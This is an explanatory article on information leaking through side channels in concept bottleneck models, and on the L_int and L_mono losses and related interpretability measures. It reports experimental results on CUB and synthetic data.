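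The main test uses CUB with a random quarter of its attribute groups, which leaves 22 concepts. The leaky model is a hybrid with 500 unnamed units and a linear head, trained with L_int. The baseline is an independently trained CBM.

| Measure | Hybrid with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Top five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 |

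For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five largest weights for each species and counted how many appeared in both models' lists. The 4.45 is the average overlap between two independent models that started from different random weights. A hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01. If the hybrid's five were picked at random from its 522 units, the average would be about 0.05, so 4.31 is far above chance.

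The hybrid also responded well to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model given all 22 true values. Large hybrids, joint logit models and CEMs trained without corrections barely responded on these 22 concepts when L_int was not used. The same kinds of model did respond when they had all 112 concepts, though less than the independent model.

The pattern held on four more tasks, including one with 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 images of each, with one exception. When models used 9 of 85 attributes to classify 50 animal species, joint soft models trained with L_int started out more accurate than independent ones but lost some accuracy as the program corrected them. Correcting a soft concept overwrites the information leaked through it, so L_int works best when that information is also stored somewhere that corrections don't change.

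### Do these measures capture interpretability?

Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who accepts the independent model as interpretable should reject the hybrid, and says most claims that the hybrid isn't interpretable are unfalsifiable because they don't define interpretability. But some critics do define it. Parisini and colleagues consider a CBM interpretable if its output "can be deterministically and uniquely traced" to the activations of meaningful concepts. The hybrid fails this standard whenever its unnamed units change an answer.

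None of the three measures tests for that. Concept AUC covers only the named units. A model can respond well to corrections and still leak heavily, as CEMs do. The weight comparison covers only five of the 522 units. Suppose that five named concepts have a weight of 2 each and the 500 unnamed units have a weight of 0.1 each. The top-five list would contain only named concepts, but the unnamed units would have five times as much weight in total. Their values are also unbounded, so a small weight can multiply a large value.

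*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. A model has functional interpretability if people can follow how the head computes its answer, and representation interpretability if the answer depends only on units that have a meaning. A linear head that copies the label from one unnamed unit has full functional interpretability but no representation interpretability.

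They propose measuring the second with the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), the share of test examples for which the model gives the same answer with and without its side channel. They switch the channel off by replacing its values with ones that don't depend on the image, for example by averaging over values from the training data.

Espinosa Zarlenga does not report this score, but the accuracies give a rough upper limit. If the hybrid without its side channel did no better than the independent model's 47.6%, switching the channel off would have to change at least 26% of the answers, so its SIS would be at most 74%. Any model that gains accuracy from information outside its concepts has a similar limit, however well it responds to corrections.

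Some reliance on side channels is unnecessary, though. Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on them. Even flexible models did so on a digit-addition task where the concepts were sufficient. Debot and Marra then trained models with a penalty on the difference between the answers with and without the side channel. In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity is young, the penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as gray hair, while accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

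Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, take a middle position. Their model, CREAM, has a side channel, but training randomly switches the whole channel off to keep the head from depending on it too much. They tested it on small images of clothing with concepts such as "tops", which covers both T-shirts and shirts. The true concepts alone allow 60% accuracy. CREAM reached 92.4% with its side channel and 57.1% without it, while an ordinary network reached 92.7%. The leakage was close to what benign leakage should look like, because the side channel's units varied strongly for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts cannot separate, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can.

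Kalampalikis and colleagues also measure what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts. They calculate the concepts' importance by averaging how much the concepts reduce the loss alone and how much they reduce it further when added to the side channel. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 0.6, the side channel alone by 0.9, and both together by 1.0. The concepts get (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 and the side channel gets (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, so the concepts' share is 35%. Kalampalikis and colleagues require a share above 50%. Models that almost never had the side channel switched off in training fell short, and models with a higher share gained more from corrections. Even a model that meets the threshold can get nearly half of its predictive power from units with no known meaning.

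Espinosa Zarlenga answers the general objection by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions when its concepts are incomplete. The second claim confuses the model's prediction with the true label. In a hard, independently trained model, the predicted concepts fully explain the model's prediction, even when it is wrong. They cannot explain the part of the true label that depends on information outside the concepts. A user of the hybrid gets better predictions, but cannot tell from the concepts which predictions depend on the unnamed units.

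### Better concepts or a different kind of model

That difference matters most when a person has to take responsibility for a decision. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't record. A leaky model may encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. When a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation then changes for a reason that is unrelated to the grade and hidden from the doctor.

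They say that if no further concept labels are available, the task is "not amenable to a concept-based approach" with that data. They also consider CEMs potentially unsuitable for high-risk uses, and warn that a model can rely on a side channel so heavily that it becomes an ordinary network. But they write that mild leakage in soft models trained with a high λ may be acceptable for some uses, because the named concepts can still matter more than the leak.

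This changes the choice that Espinosa Zarlenga presents. A leaky model may well be better than an inaccurate one, but a hospital could also collect better concepts, or use an ordinary network without claiming that it is interpretable.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, work on the last option by looking for signs that a concept is missing. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows only the distances to the two poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But going underground shortens both distances, by the paper's measure, which contradicts the traveller's picture of the Earth. Depth is the missing concept, and they call the contradiction frustration.

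One measure of frustration in a network compares pairs of known concepts with features that a second network finds without labels. A pair is frustrated if the known concepts point in opposite directions but both align with the same unlabelled feature, or if they point in the same direction but align with it in opposite ways. The measure gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction. In 50 simulations, it was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005), while a version that ignored the prediction did not distinguish them (p = 0.12).

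The method can miss gaps. In the simulation's flat Earth case, depth was again missing from the concepts and the task depended on it, but the method didn't detect the gap because depth was unrelated to the known concepts and so caused no contradiction. Even when the method finds a gap, someone still has to name and label the new concept, which is the expense that started the argument.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

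The two camps have since worked together. Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a senior author of both papers by Parisini and colleagues, co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). It examines what happens when a person corrects only some of a model's concepts, as most people would if there were hundreds.

They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

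η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average task loss after the program has corrected the concepts in S, and R_∅ is the loss before any correction. The side channel stays as it was. A positive value means that the corrections made the predictions worse on average. If S contains every concept, this is endpoint harm, and otherwise it is partial harm. L_int trains the model only at the endpoint.

The paper first proves that harm can occur even when leakage is approximately benign. Its example has one known concept c and one missing factor u, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is y = c + b·u, with b greater than 1. The encoder predicts the concept as ĉ, which is wrong with probability p. The side channel contains ĉ XOR u, which is 0 if ĉ equals u and 1 if it doesn't. The head recovers u by taking the XOR of the side channel and the concept value it receives.

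Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0, so the label is 1, and the encoder wrongly predicts 0 for the concept.

| | Concept value | Side channel | Recovered u | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The side channel makes sense only in combination with the wrong concept value, so correcting the concept garbles u. This raises the mean squared error over all cases from p to b²p, or from 0.1 to 0.9 when p = 0.1 and b = 3. The increase has no upper limit as b grows.

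In this example, localisation holds exactly, but sufficiency holds only approximately. The side channel falls short of sufficiency by the entropy of the encoder's errors, which is 0.47 bits when p is 0.1 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. At p = 0.01, the same harm of 0.8 requires a b of 9. If sufficiency held exactly, p would be 0 and there would be no errors to correct, so the theorem does not show that perfectly benign leakage can cause harm. But the definition requires only approximate equality, and every real encoder makes some errors.

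Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that properties of the representation cannot guarantee good corrections, because the head matters too. The result also proves this in an extreme form. It does not count against L_int. Here the only concept is also the last one, so L_int would penalise the harm directly and push the encoder towards putting u itself in the side channel. Experiments are needed to determine whether L_int prevents partial harm.

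### Penalising every harmful step

Verghese and colleagues propose an additional loss, L_mono, based on a simple requirement. If correcting one more concept never raises the average loss, no sequence of corrections can do harm. Models have far too many possible sequences to check them all, so training samples them:

1. Choose how many concepts have already been corrected, from none to all but one, with equal probability.
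2. Put the concepts in random order. The chosen number of concepts from the start of the list forms the set S, and the next one is concept i.
3. Compute the task loss for each example with S corrected, and again with i corrected as well.
4. If the loss rises, count the rise as a penalty. If it falls or stays the same, the penalty is zero.
5. Average the penalties over the examples and over several sampled steps, usually five per batch.

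In symbols,

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S) ]

where ℓ_S is the loss on one example with S corrected. Suppose a correction lowers the probability of the right species from 0.6 to 0.5. The loss rises from 0.51 to 0.69, so the penalty is 0.18. If the next correction raises the probability to 0.8, the penalty is zero, but the earlier 0.18 still counts.

The penalty could also distort the model's concept predictions. To prevent this, training treats the predictions as fixed when computing L_mono, so the penalty can change only the side channel and the head.

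L_mono is stricter than the requirement behind it because it is computed separately for each example. A true fact can make the right answer less likely. If most ravens are large, even an ideal classifier should assign a higher probability to "crow" when given the fact that a particular raven is medium-sized. L_mono penalises this reasonable response, which could make the head less sensitive to corrections in general. A head that ignored the concepts would have an L_mono of zero.

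### How common is the harm, and how large?

The first test used synthetic data adapted from *Concept frustration*, with 5 known concepts and between 2 and 15 missing ones. Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 hybrid models and, for each one, checked all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int removed the average endpoint harm, but some partial harm remained. Adding L_mono reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%, although L_mono alone was less effective at the endpoint. Harmful orders were more common when the missing concepts mattered more for the label, but the largest partial harm was about the same.

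For the test on CUB, the researchers drew 80 sets of 50 attributes from the full list of 312. All the sets were very incomplete. The researchers estimated that even knowing the true concepts would leave between 60% and 86% of the uncertainty about the species. For each set, they trained three hybrid models with 32 unnamed units and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

| Measure, averaged over the 80 sets | Neither loss | L_int | L_int and L_mono |
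|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after all 50 corrections | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | |
| Largest partial harm | | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful state | | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species named correctly | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of the concepts | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point before the last correction. Each order has 49 intermediate states, so a tiny rise somewhere is hard to avoid.

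The size of the harm is more informative, and on average partial corrections did very little harm in these models, even without L_mono. A rise of 0.0054 in the loss lowers the geometric mean probability of the right species by about half a percent, for example from 50% to 49.7%. This is the worst of about 25,000 states per model, and with L_mono the fall shrinks to 0.04%.

However, averages can hide serious harm to individual cases. A rise of 0.0054 could come from small changes to all 2,374 test photographs, or from 13 photographs in which the probability of the right species falls to about a third of what it was. There could be more than 13 such photographs if gains on others offset them. For a doctor with one patient, the distribution of these changes matters more than the average, and the paper's measures do not describe that distribution.

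The corrections also helped little. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts improved the typical probability by only about 0.2%. The hybrids in Espinosa Zarlenga's test gained much more, probably because that test used CUB's usual species-level labels, which are strong evidence of the species, while Verghese and colleagues used the noisier original labels for each photograph. In the Verghese test, the heads seem to have relied mainly on the unnamed units, which L_int by itself allows.

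Some of the remaining harm may not come from leakage. A "correction" to a mislabelled attribute supplies false information. The program also corrected attributes one at a time, so a bird could briefly be recorded as having both red and black wings. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that such implausible combinations can cause harm, and suggest sampling more plausible ones in training. They also note that real users would not choose concepts at random. Someone who corrects all the wing colours together, as Koh and colleagues' program did, would avoid many of these states without any change to the model.
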